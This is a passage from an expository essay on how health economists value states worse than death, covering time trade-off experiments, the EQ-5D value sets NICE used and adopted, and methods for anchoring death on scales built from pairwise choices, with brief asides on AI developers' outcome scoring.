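The four-person example shows how that can happen. Suppose we shuffle its seven negative answers at random among the seven places they occupy. B might get −0.7, −0.1 and −0.4, and D might get −1.0 and −0.1, so both now rate the worst state above a milder one. The slopes of the four lines become −0.078 for A, −0.036 for B, −0.054 for C and −0.060 for D. All four lines still slope down, and they would after any shuffle, because every positive answer is at the mild end and every negative one is at the severe end. Steeper lines among people with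 more negative answers don't require any sensitivity either. Someone who never goes below zero can fall by at most 1, while someone who starts near 1 and gives −0.8 to several severe states falls much further, even without distinguishing between those states.

Jakubczyk also ran the opposite test, replacing the negative values with simulated ones that fell with severity for each individual, and then found a significant correlation across the whole sample. Selection can hide individual sensitivity completely when people who switch to negative answers start at −0.1, as they do in the table. In the Polish data, it would not have hidden a sensitivity as strong as the one Jakubczyk simulated. In Singapore, too, most people who switched can't have started just below zero, since the negative answers averaged around −0.9.

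That leaves the Dutch slopes of −0.041 and −0.028, which look like direct evidence about individuals. The equation behind them is

V = b₀ + b₁ × S + b₂ × S × W

where V is the value, S is the severity and W is 1 for a negative answer and 0 otherwise. It allows the positive and negative answers different slopes but gives them a single intercept, b₀, so both lines have to start at the same point at severity 0. The negative answers all lie far below that point and well to the right of it. A line that has to reach them from there will be steep even if the answers themselves are flat.

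Suppose D had given 0.5 and 0.2 to the two milder states and then −0.8 to both of the others. The two negative answers contain no information about severity, and a line fitted to them with its own intercept would have a slope of 0. With the shared intercept, the best fit has an intercept of 0.53 and slopes of −0.028 for the positive answers and −0.075 for the negative ones. (Read literally, b₂ is only the difference between the two slopes, here −0.047.) The shared intercept produces the steeper slope below zero, while the match with the Dutch figure for positive values is a coincidence.

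The same problem appears among the 41 people whom Roudijk and colleagues excluded from this analysis because their positive values had steeply rising slopes, which seemed inconsistent. All 41 had between six and nine negative answers, and they included all ten respondents with exactly nine. A person with nine negative answers out of ten has only one other answer, and a single answer can't rise or fall with severity. The slope came from the equation, because nine negative answers lower the shared starting point and the line must then rise to reach the remaining answer.

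The shared intercept could therefore produce the Dutch result on its own, so the figure of −0.041 can't show that people distinguish between states below death. Refitting the Dutch data with a separate intercept would show how much sensitivity remains. Roudijk and colleagues were still right that a flat average doesn't prove that each person's answers are flat. Jakubczyk showed that the standard task is insensitive, but not whether this is because people lack preferences between terrible states or because the task fails to record them.

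### Changing the question

If people have no such preferences, asking a different question should do no better. In *Modifying the Composite Time Trade-Off Method to Improve Its Discriminatory Power*, Jakubczyk, Lipman and colleagues tried this in 2021. They interviewed 478 students online, and each student valued the same ten states. One group did the standard task, and two groups did new versions of it.

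In the standard group, interviewers asked an extra question of anyone who had given up all the years, as Jakubczyk describes in *Zwiększanie wrażliwości metody composite time trade-off w szacowaniu użyteczności stanów zdrowia*, a set of Polish slides about the experiment. Respondents compared five years in the state plus five healthy years with ten years of each. If the state is worth exactly −1, the good and bad years cancel out in both options, so the two are equal. Anyone who prefers the shorter option must value the state below −1. Respondents preferred it in 92% of cases, so nearly all of the scores of −1 were too high.

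In the new versions, Jakubczyk and colleagues reversed the direction of the trade to avoid loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The interviewer made an offer that included the bad state and improved the offer by adding healthy years, rather than asking respondents to give up healthy years to escape the state. One version used the same format for states above and below death, and both allowed values below −1. The share of negative answers was 38% and 40% in the new versions, compared with 25% in the standard one, and negative values now became lower as severity rose. The mean value of 55555 was −2.15 and −2.52 in the new versions, compared with −0.53 in the standard one. But respondents found the new versions harder and contradicted themselves more often.

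These students could clearly rank states below death when the task let them, but the values they gave are less reliable. A mean of −2.52 implies that each year in 55555 cancels out about two and a half healthy years, and the 2010 trial had already shown that people give lower values when the task allows lower ones.

The new versions changed several things at once. *Making Composite Time Trade-Off Sensitive for Worse-than-Dead Health States* (2025) separates them. In this experiment 480 people valued 12 states each in one of four versions of the task:

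| Change to the standard task | Did negative values fall with severity? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No opening choice between immediate death and ten years in the state | Yes |
| Values below −1 allowed | No |
| Random starting point below zero | No |

Removing the opening question helped, but removing the floor at −1 alone did not, so the floor was not the main cause. Jakubczyk had already suggested in the slides that the opening question screens some people out of giving negative values. People are reluctant to say outright that they would rather die now than live ten years in a state, so those with only a mild preference for death may choose the state. The standard task then can't give them a negative value. The people who do choose death tend to have strong feelings and go straight to very low values.

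The other results fit this explanation. Without the opening question, 46.5% of answers were negative, compared with 26.3% with it, but the average negative answer was milder, at −0.57 instead of −0.75. The standard data had apparently missed many slightly negative judgements. In *This Dead or That Dead*, Jakubczyk and Schneider likewise report that the ordinary and lead-time questions give considerably different results about which states are worse than dead, although in theory the results should match.

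*Assessing a dire fate* (2025) extends the finding to choices under risk, with an experiment in which 198 people completed time trade-offs and several forms of the standard gamble. With both methods, negative values followed severity better when a single procedure covered all states than when separate procedures were used above and below death. The single-procedure time trade-off again put more states below death and gave lower values than the composite one. A single procedure can therefore give researchers a better ordering of the worst states, but it also changes the estimate of how many states are worse than dead.

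Respondents' accounts of their reasoning also suggest that negative answers carry information. In *How Do Individuals Value Worse-Than-Dead EQ-5D-5L Health States*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in Singapore who had rated at least one state worse than death. Most had thought carefully about the illness, how long it would last, their beliefs and the consequences, and could make complicated trades between years and health. Some took shortcuts, such as ignoring part of the description or going by their first emotional reaction. The task itself caused several difficulties, including switching from the ordinary questions to the lead-time ones.

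*The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death* (Lang, Lipman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,000 people in the UK, found that people who supported euthanasia more strongly or were less religious were more likely to rate states as worse than death. Random answers would not correlate with people's convictions in this way. Among respondents who were not religious, the share of states rated worse than death also grew with the time spent in them, whereas QALYs assume that each year in a state has the same value.

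Another response is to take death out of the task. *Testing “Pits” Time Trade-Off* (2024) describes a version that measures every state against 55555, the "pits" state, so that one procedure covers the whole range. To calculate QALYs, researchers still have to find where death lies on the resulting scale.

### Recording every negative answer as "0 or lower"

Yang, Rand and Luo (2023), in *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1*, examined how much would be lost by ignoring the size of the negative answers. They returned to the data from the same five countries and estimated two value sets for each. One used the usual Tobit model, which treats −1 as "−1 or lower". The other treated every negative answer as "0 or lower", which in effect gives everything below death the same coarse label, whether the answer was −0.05 or −1.

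The model based on the coarser data fitted better and had fewer logical inconsistencies, such as a worse level of a problem getting a better value. Its values were higher and covered a narrower range. The order of importance of some of the five dimensions also changed, which matters if the value set is used to compare a treatment for pain with one for immobility. But once rescaled to a common range, the two sets of predicted values agreed almost perfectly.

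A method that treats all negative answers alike still keeps some information about how bad states are, because it records how many people give those answers. In the four-person example, the number of answers below zero is 0 at severity 5, then 1, 2 and 4. The label doesn't show how bad each person thinks a state is, but the counts still put the states in the right order because people's answers fall below zero at different severities. A Tobit model uses these shares together with the positive answers, and can predict a value below 0 for a state even when the lowest recorded answer is "0 or lower".

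This only works while people disagree about whether a state is worse than dead. In the Dutch study, everyone valued 55555, the worst state on the questionnaire, but 382 of the 983 respondents gave no negative answers, so at least 382 answers for that state were at or above zero. Once all four people in the example put a state below death, the count is 4 out of 4, and it would be the same for a far worse state.

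Yang and colleagues also used data from the standard task, whose negative answers followed severity poorly. Their near-perfect agreement shows that the coarse label loses little information from such answers, but it might lose much more from a task that does record differences below death. The gap between 55555 and prolonged torture is a harder case for an AI developer than any in these surveys. Almost everyone might call both bad, and with one label for everything below death, no number of additional annotators would show which was worse.

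## Britain's newer value sets and what a floor changes

Britain has produced three EQ-5D value sets since the York group's 1993 survey. They differ on how bad the worst health state is and how many states are worse than dead. NICE rejected a replacement published in 2018 and relied on the 1993 survey until 2026. The set it has now adopted has almost the same lowest value as the 1993 set, but it makes some medicines look much worse value for money and others somewhat better.

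### The set that NICE rejected

The 1993 survey gave 33333, the worst 3L state, a value of −0.594 and put 84 of the 243 states (34.6%) below zero. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, which presented the 2018 set for England, notes that every other country's 3L set had a higher minimum and fewer negative values. The 2018 set gave 55555, its worst state, a value of −0.285 and put 159 of 3,125 states (5.1%) below zero. A treatment that took someone from the worst state to full health would therefore gain 1.594 QALYs a year on the old scale and 1.285 on the new one.

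The new values came from interviews with 996 people in 2012 and 2013, which produced little data below zero. Of nearly 10,000 time trade-off answers, 400 were exactly −1 and only 145 lay between 0 and −0.5. The share of negative answers also varied by interviewer.

*The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) is an independent review of the set, commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care. The reviewers looked for pairs of states in which one is better on at least one dimension and worse on none, and counted an answer as inconsistent if the better state did not get the higher value. Of the 912 people whose answers went into the model, 47% were inconsistent in more than a fifth of their tasks, compared with 24% in the 1993 data.

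Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, the five researchers who produced the 2018 set, objected to this definition in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (2020). They point out that it counts someone who gives −1 to both 44444 and 55555 as inconsistent, even though the task doesn't allow a lower value for 55555. In the reviewers' own figures, 668 of the 1,000 people in the original data gave some other state a value no higher than that of 55555, but only 289 gave one a strictly lower value, so the other 379 had only ties. Some of the ties may be careless answers, but the floor at −1 would produce ties among careful respondents too.

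Using a conventional definition of inconsistency and no exclusions, van Hout and colleagues found that 56.7% of the new respondents had at least one inconsistency, compared with 75.2% of those in 1993. That weakens the claim that the new data were worse than the old. But because this measure counts anyone with a single inconsistency, it doesn't show whether more of the new respondents made many errors. They also note that the 1993 set, which NICE kept using, had never had a formal review of this kind.

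### What it means to censor a zero

The statistical model behind the 2018 set treated some answers at −1, 0 and 1 as censored. The reason at −1 is that the task stops there and some people would have gone lower.

Hernandez Alava and colleagues considered it a mistake to censor values at 1. They argued that no state can be better than full health, so 1 is a real limit, and a model that allows for hidden values above it will overvalue mild illness. Van Hout and colleagues replied that they never supposed such values existed. They argued that errors near the top of the scale can only go downwards, so a plain average makes mild states look too bad, and censoring corrects for this. They compared the model's values with the answers for the five mildest states and saw no sign of bias. For 11112 (slight anxiety or depression and no other problems), the mean answer was 0.853, the median 0.95 and the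 model's value 0.922. The model's value was above the mean for all five states, by 0.05 to 0.08. The comparison can't show whether the low answers were mistakes, so it can't show whether the model's higher values are a correction or an error.

The 2018 model censored the answers of 150 people at 0, meaning that it treated their zeros as "0 or lower". These people had given 0 to more than one state, and the assumption was that they were unwilling to go lower. The model did the same for 27 people who had given 55555 a value of 0 but several milder states negative values. Suppose a respondent's values fall steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 as the states get worse, and the two worst states then both get 0. Treating those zeros as exact would stop the decline at 0, the value of death, whereas censoring allows the model to continue it and put 55555 at, say, −0.3.

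Reading a zero as "0 or lower" is reasonable if the respondent wanted to avoid saying "I would rather die". But some people believe that no illness is worse than death, and the model assigns them a preference they would reject. Both kinds of respondent give the same answers. The assumption also can't explain why the 2018 set had so few states below zero, because it pushes the estimates down.

The reviewers also objected to the estimation, which uses repeated random sampling and should settle on stable results. They reran it with far more repetitions, and it still did not settle. Van Hout and colleagues answered that other versions of the model had given very similar values.

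NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* explains that a value set that misrepresented public preferences could misdirect public money, but that a new survey would be slow and expensive. After four independent experts also raised concerns about the data and the modelling, NICE decided not to use the 2018 set. In its *Position statement*, NICE told companies that had collected 5L answers from patients to convert them to 3L values, so QALYs were still calculated using judgements from 1993.

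### A new survey and a new price for a QALY

Researchers held the 1,200 interviews for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* between January and September 2023, more than nine in ten by video call. Independent experts checked the data at five points, and the researchers left out answers that respondents marked as ones they would reconsider. Anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more in this set than in the 1993 set. The value of 55555 is −0.567.

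The new minimum of −0.567 is lower than the mean of −0.480 that survey respondents gave 55555 once the excluded answers were removed. Censoring at −1 pulls the estimate for the worst state down, though part of the gap may come from fitting one formula to all the states at once. The 1993 minimum of −0.594 was calculated differently, because the York group rescaled its negative answers. The closeness of the two minimums is therefore weak evidence that the public's view of the worst state has stayed the same.

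NICE consulted on the new value set in April 2026. It proposed using the values in evaluations that started after the change and not reopening old decisions solely because of the change. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, reports that NICE confirmed the adoption on 27 August 2026 in an interim methods statement.

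In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) estimated the effects by converting the 3L values to the new 5L ones in the economic models from 39 past decisions, leaving everything else unchanged. The medians below are from NICE's summary of their results.

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
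| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the middle group, the cost per QALY rose in four of the eleven cases. The last group includes treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and alopecia. All eleven of its decisions became less favourable.

NICE acknowledges that the last figure is large but warns that it comes from a small sample of treatments, most of which bring very small QALY gains. It also expects that companies can compensate by cutting prices. Only the extra cost over the old treatment counts, so if a new medicine costs £1,000 and the old treatment £900, a £40 price cut removes 40% of the extra cost. NICE doesn't expect a significant loss of access, but it bases this on confidential commercial data that outsiders can't check. Its equality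 assessment lists people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who may lose out.

The industry association examined 71 appraisals and found the same pattern. Lamb writes that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The association represents companies that don't want to lower their prices, but its concern about access follows from the same arithmetic.

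### The same floor under a different scale

These effects come from changes in the values of the states above the floor, not from the floor itself, which moved by only 0.027. In an invented example, a treatment raises a patient's 3L value from 0.40 to 0.70 for ten years, a gain of 3 QALYs. On the new scale, the same two conditions have values of 0.60 and 0.79. Both values are higher, but they are closer together, so the gain is only 1.9 QALYs. If the treatment costs an extra £72,000, the cost per QALY rises from £24,000 to about £37,900.

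A cancer medicine that gives someone two more years in the better of those conditions would previously have produced 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 QALYs and would now produce 2 × 0.79 = 1.58. At an extra cost of £53,200, its cost per QALY would fall from £38,000 to about £33,700. NICE now works with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Although neither patient was ever near the bottom of the scale, the first treatment's cost per QALY has risen from below that range to above it, and the cancer medicine's has fallen from above the range to inside it.

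The averages of the three value sets show the shift. If every step between levels of a problem were equally bad, the average value of all possible states would be halfway between the values of the worst state and full health.

| Value set | Worst state | Halfway to full health | Actual average over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3L, interviews in 1993 | −0.594 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5L for England, 2018 | −0.285 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
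| 5L for the UK, 2026 | −0.567 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The 2026 set has the floor of the first set and an average much closer to that of the second. The 3L average is low partly because the 1993 model deducts 0.269 from any state with a problem at the worst level, on top of the deduction for the problem itself. According to Biz and colleagues, this affects 211 of the 243 states, and 210 of those have values below 0.5. A treatment that relieves a patient's only problem at the worst level therefore gains an extra 0.269.

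The 2018 set also helps test how much the floor matters. Biz and colleagues report that earlier studies of that set found the same pattern, with life-extending treatments doing better and other treatments doing worse. Lowering the worst value from −0.285 to −0.567 has not reversed it. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, places the compression mainly among mild to moderate states, where most trial patients are.

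The public's values are only one cause, because people also describe the same health differently when they have five levels to choose from. The conversion from 3L to 5L includes this effect. Someone who ticks the worst of three levels may tick the fourth of five, and so get a value above the floor. The order of some states also differs between the two sets, so an improvement on one scale can be a deterioration on the other.

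OHE also questions whether the public wants this result. The new values favour more time alive, but they come from interviews that ask people about their own health. When researchers instead ask how the health service should set priorities for patients near the end of life, many people prefer better quality of life to more time.

A developer who gives death and everything worse the same lowest score faces a similar problem. Even if the score for death stays fixed, the score for a serious injury can move closer to it or further away, and that distance affects how much risk of death a system would accept to prevent injuries.

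### Medians instead of means

All three value sets estimate an average, so they depend on how far below zero people's answers go. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, reanalysed the 2023 interviews and ranked states by a quantile instead. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of the answers lies, and the median is the quantile for one half. Both had advised on the 2026 set, Manski on its steering group and Mullahy on its quality-control team.

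Suppose nine people value a state. Five of them answer 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other four answer −0.1. The mean is 0.21, and the median, the fifth answer in order, is 0.3. If the four change their answers to −1, the mean falls to −0.19, which makes the state worse than dead. The median is still 0.3, and would be even if they answered −39. The median falls below zero only if a fifth person gives a negative answer. If the four stay at −1 and the person at 0.3 switches to −0.2, the median becomes −0.2.

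Manski and Mullahy therefore don't need to know the size of the negative answers, and they record each one simply as 0 or lower. They also treat the other answers as ranges, because the task moves in steps. These are some of their results:

| State | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35143 | 0.228 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 55333 | 0.228 | 0 or lower | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
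| 55424 | −0.066 | 0 or lower | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| 43555 | −0.256 | 0 or lower | 0 or lower | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 55555 | −0.480 | 0 or lower | 0 or lower | 0.05 or lower |

State 55424 is worse than death by its mean value but clearly better than death by its median. Of the 102 states in the survey, 13 have a negative mean, and seven of these have a median at or above zero. The first two states in the table have the same mean, but 55333 is better by the median and worse by the lower quartile because people disagree more about it.

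Manski and Mullahy treat the choice of quantile as a choice about fairness. A lower quantile gives priority to the people who consider the state worst. At the extreme, it becomes the philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging a society by the position of its worst-off member. Manski and Mullahy also criticise the Tobit model. Unlike a median, it assumes that the underlying values follow a bell curve, and it can give misleading estimates when they don't.

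The median discards information that many people would want to keep. In the nine-person example, four people dread the state so much that a year in it would cancel a healthy one, but the median would be the same if they had barely preferred death. Medians are also harder to use in the QALY calculation. The average of a total is the sum of the averages of its parts, so researchers can value each year separately and add the results, but medians don't add up this way.

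In the last two rows of the table, more than half the respondents put the state below zero. The coarser data therefore give 43555 and 55555 the same median, "0 or lower", which cannot rank them. The upper quartile still separates them, because more than a quarter of the respondents considered 43555 better than death. If everyone put a state below zero, every quantile would be "0 or lower".

### What 55555 leaves out

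All these methods can value only what the questionnaire describes. Someone in state 55555 can't walk about, wash or dress, can't carry out their usual activities, is in extreme pain or discomfort and is extremely anxious or depressed. A terribly ill patient at home with family and a prisoner under torture might both tick those five boxes. The code doesn't cover captivity, the knowledge that someone is inflicting the pain on purpose, or threats against the prisoner's children. "Extreme" has no upper limit, so respondents have to use their own idea of extreme pain, which may be the worst they have felt or seen.

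Other instruments have different lowest scores. The SF-6D, another general health questionnaire, describes 18,000 states, and its British value set gives none of them a score below zero. The values came from standard gambles, so both the descriptions and the method may contribute to the lack of negative scores. For the Australian AQoL, the floor that Richardson and Hawthorne applied determined whether the worst state scored above or below zero. These scores depend on the descriptions, the questions and the statistics as well as on how bad people think the states are, and none of them measures the worst thing that could happen to someone.

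An AI developer who took −0.567 as the value of the worst possible outcome would get the strange result that one additional healthy year makes up for about 21 months of anything that scores 55555, including torture.

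## Placing death on a scale built from pairwise choices

The value of −0.567 for 55555 can be read as worse than death because the interviewers asked about death. Scores from pairwise choices, whether between health states or between a chatbot's answers, have no zero point that represents death. Health economists have tried several ways of adding one, and its position depends on how and whom they ask.

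### What the choices leave open

Economists usually analyse choices with a *logit model*. It assumes that a person's liking for an option has a steady part and a random part, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. If V is the steady part and s the size of the random part, or noise, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))/s))

With s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers see only how often people choose A, so they can estimate the difference divided by the noise, but not either one separately. Suppose A is 2 units better than B for everyone. Attentive respondents, with s = 1, choose A 88% of the time, and tired respondents, with s = 2, choose it 73% of the time. The estimated gap is 2 for the attentive group and 1 for the tired group, although both care equally about the difference. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues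 (2008) point out in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that infinitely many combinations of difference and noise fit the same odds.

Two anchors solve this problem. If researchers know the scores of full health and dead, they can divide each state's distance from dead by the distance between the two, as on the visual analogue scale. The noise cancels out, provided it is the same in every comparison. But the result depends on where dead lies, and choices between living states contain no information about that. In this invented example, the scores in the second column come from such choices:

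| State | Score | Value if dead scores −5 | Value if dead scores −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate illness | −2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Worst state | −6 | −0.2 | 0.25 |

Both sets of values fit the choices equally well, yet the worst state is worse than dead in one and better in the other.

### Finding the zero

Researchers can offer "dead" as one of the options. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, 400 people in Barcelona chose between pairs of EQ-5D-5L states and also said whether each state was worse than dead. The analysts treated dead as one more option with its own score. Illness lowered the values less in this model than in lead-time trade-offs with the same people.

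Adding durations to the choices avoids the direct question. Respondents might choose between ten years in severe pain and three years in mild pain. Analysts then multiply the length of a life by the value of each year, as in a QALY calculation. A life of no length is therefore worth 0 in any state of health, and *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* uses this assumption, called the *zero condition*, to set dead at 0. If a year in full health adds 0.5 to the score and a year in some state adds 0.2, the state's value is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If a year in a worse state takes 0.1 off the score, its value is −0.2, and people should prefer less time in it. This only works if people weigh each year by the health in it. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, an Australian interview study, describes that assumption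 as contested.

A third approach places death within each person's own ranking of health states. *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 76 people in England, using three levels for each EQ-5D dimension. Respondents rated how important it was to them to avoid problems on each dimension, and a spreadsheet used their ratings to rank all 243 states for each person. The interviewer then asked whether they would rather live ten years in the worst state, 33333, or die now. Those who chose death got the same question about the state halfway up their ranking. Each further answer halved the range of states where death could fall, leaving only 15 or 16 after five answers. The researchers assigned the middle of that range a value of 0.

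Eighteen people chose to live in 33333, so the method could not place death for them. Fourteen of the 18 said they could not think of any health problem bad enough that they would rather die. At the other extreme, one respondent placed death between full health and 12221, which means moderate problems on three dimensions. This put death only 1/32 of the way from full health to the worst state, 33333. The worst state was therefore 31 times as far below death as full health was above it, which gave it a value of −31. The answers of −39 in the York survey also came from dividing by a very small distance. The researchers excluded this respondent, whose value would have lowered the mean of a sample of 60 by about half a point.

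*Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2026) describes an online version of the method that gives everyone a value. People who prefer 55555 to being dead mark where 55555 falls on a line between being dead and having no health problems, while the others answer six choice questions. Like the composite time trade-off, this version uses different tasks for states better and worse than being dead, so the two halves of the scale may not match.

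### Four methods, one group of people

Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, tested four methods on the same 299 British adults. The respondents valued states for themselves, using the 3L version of the EQ-5D, and for a ten-year-old child, using a version written for young people. Three of the methods show whether each person considered 33333 better than dead:

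| Method | Better than dead for oneself | Better than dead for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 36.8% | 70.2% |
| Time trade-off with healthy years added at the end | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Location of dead in a personal ranking | 23.1% | 32.8% |

Shah and colleagues found that the three methods broadly agreed, in that with each one people gave the worst state, 33333, a higher average value for a child than for an adult. Individual answers agreed much less, which an average can hide. Only 53% of people put 33333 on the same side of death with all three methods when judging for themselves, and 36.5% did when judging for a child.

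The fourth method, choices with durations, gave 33333 a value of −0.80 for adults if every year counts equally. If the value of time grows with the square root of its length, the same choices give −0.47, and the best-fitting power gives −0.23. Adding durations therefore replaces the question about death with an assumption about the value of time, and the position of zero depends on that assumption. In the questions about a child, respondents paid so much attention to length of life that the model gave some states higher values than clearly better ones.

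Of the people who preferred 33333 to death for themselves, 54% could still describe a health problem so bad that they would rather die, usually a vegetative state or severe brain damage. In the earlier interviews about personal rankings, only four of the 18 could do so.

### People who never choose death

Someone who believes life is always worth living will choose any living state over death every time. Under the logit model, the gap between two scores is 4.6 if a person chooses one option 99% of the time, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. At 100% no finite gap is large enough, so if living states have finite scores, the score of death is minus infinity. Flynn and colleagues prove this and warn that fitting the model to a sample that mixes such people with others hides the problem.

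Suppose 60 people would choose death over the worst state 70% of the time, and 40 people would never choose death. Together they choose death in 42% of cases, so a model that treats them all alike puts the worst state above death by ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. This fits neither group, since the state lies 0.85 below death for the 60 people and infinitely far above it for the 40. With 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second, the model would put the state 0.24 below death, even though the preferences within each group are the same. The estimate therefore depends on both how bad the state is and how many people would never choose death.

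Flynn and colleagues asked 282 people aged 65 or over to judge 16 states each from ICECAP, a questionnaire that describes older people's quality of life. Each state gives one of four levels for attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. Seventy-three people considered at least one of their states not worth living. Another 39 told the interviewer, without being asked, that life is always worth living, often because it is God-given. The other 170 are harder to classify, since some might have chosen death on another day or in a worse state.

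The choices put death 0.993 below the worst state, 11111, and put 22222 at 2.942 above it. That makes 22222 about 3.96 times as far from death as the worst state is. Other answers from the same survey gave 22222 a value of 0.556 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For the two sets of answers to agree, death must lie at a distance d below the worst state such that

(0.556 + d) / d = 3.96

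so d is about 0.19. Once death is at 0 and the best state at 1, the worst state has a value of 0.19/1.19, or 0.16.

Flynn and colleagues then drew new samples from these respondents, varying the share of people who had ever chosen death:

| Share who ever chose death | Value of 11111 | Value of 22222 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.260 | 0.671 |
| 25% | 0.159 | 0.627 |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.559 |
| 75% | −0.132 | 0.497 |

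The mix of people in the sample determines whether the worst state is better or worse than death. ICECAP was not designed to calculate QALYs, and the survey included no time trade-offs, so the size of the error in a real value set is unknown.

A person who never chooses death may still give up three years out of ten to avoid a state, which gives that state a value of 0.7. The comparison with death can't detect this, because the person makes the same choice whether the state is mild or terrible. Flynn and colleagues therefore recommend tasks in which both the length and the quality of life vary. Such tasks would cover everyone, but they bring back the assumptions about time that shifted the zero point in the study of adults and children.

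### The same question in other words

Even when people compare a state directly with death, their answers depend on the wording. In *This Dead or That Dead*, Jakubczyk and Schneider ran an online experiment with 361 participants, using six wordings that should in theory have been equivalent. Each participant judged nine EQ-5D-5L states with three of the wordings. The table shows how the odds of calling a state worse than dead differed from the odds under the ordinary time trade-off question. The last column applies each difference to a hypothetical state that 30% of people call worse than dead under the ordinary question.

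| Wording | Change in the odds | Share calling the invented state worse than dead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary time trade-off | none | 30% |
| Lead time added | 2.7 times higher | 54% |
| Focus on length of life | 1.5 times higher | 39% |
| Focus on improvements in quality of life | more than 5 times lower | under 8% |
| Death not immediate | no significant change | about 30% |
| No mention of the process of dying | no significant change | about 30% |

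The last two results count against the idea that people simply recoil from the thought of sudden death or of dying. Answers depended much more on whether the question emphasised years or improvements. The share of people who would put the invented state below death ranged from more than half to almost none, depending on the wording.

Changing the story around a health state can also change where people place it relative to death. *Does context matter?* (2025) asked some respondents to imagine that they were receiving palliative care, with three months to live and limited support. The share of EQ-5D-5L states valued below death rose from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK, from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland. These increases are weaker evidence of unstable preferences, because the story adds facts that could reasonably change someone's mind.

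### A scale without death

Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, propose to stop asking about death. Measurement theory requires an interval scale to have two fixed points, but neither has to be death. A standard gamble works with any two outcomes as its best and worst results. When Torrance and colleagues gave the dead state a value of 0 in 1972, they called the choice arbitrary.

Sampson and colleagues also argue that being dead is not a state of health. On the EQ-5D-5L, a dead person would have the code 55511, meaning unable to do anything but free of pain and anxiety, and many value sets value that code above zero. People may also want to live or die for reasons unrelated to health, such as religion. In a review of 66 valuation studies, 36 excluded answers because of how respondents dealt with death. Possible replacements for "dead" include the worst state on the questionnaire,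 the worst state imaginable, unconsciousness and "a state as bad as being dead". In small experiments, that last phrase produced more usable answers than "dead".

Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier object that a model that multiplies quality by time needs one state whose duration makes no difference, and that only being dead qualifies. According to a 2018 summary of their work by their university hospital, Radboudumc, the position of dead on the scale also determines, in practice, how much weight saving lives gets relative to improving them.

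If a treatment changes a patient's remaining years from T₀ to T₁ and the value of each year from u₀ to u₁, the gain is T₁u₁ − T₀u₀. Moving the zero adds the same number c to u₀ and u₁, which changes the gain by c × (T₁ − T₀). Sampson and colleagues are therefore right that the zero is arbitrary when a treatment leaves length of life unchanged, but the choice of zero affects the gain when a treatment extends life.

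Suppose 55555 is at 0, full health is at 1 and people would place death at 0.2. One treatment gives a patient four more years in a state at 0.5, and another raises a patient from 0.5 to 0.8 for six years.

| Where the zero is | Four more years | Six better years |
|---|---|---|
| At 55555, with nothing counted for time spent dead | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
| At death, after rescaling | 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 | 6 × 0.375 = 2.25 |

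The order of the treatments reverses. Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, correctly replies that death can have a number other than 0 as long as the analyst applies it consistently. If each year of being dead counts as 0.2, the four extra years gain 4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.2 and the six better years gain 1.8, which restores the order and the ratio in the second row. But the analyst can only use 0.2 after finding out where death belongs relative to the other states.

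Sampson and colleagues answer that dead people gain no QALYs because they have no years to live, so nobody has to value death. In a later version of the argument, *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024), they treat QALYs as the basic unit and derive the values of states from them. This gives a workable scale, but setting 55555 at 0 makes a year in that state worth the same as no year at all, whatever people think. Researchers would be choosing death's position instead of measuring it, and any other replacement anchor would involve a similar choice. ICECAP's published scores run from the worst state to the best without including death, and *Happy with Your Capabilities?* notes that this leaves death's position on the scale unclear.

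### Whose comparison with death counts

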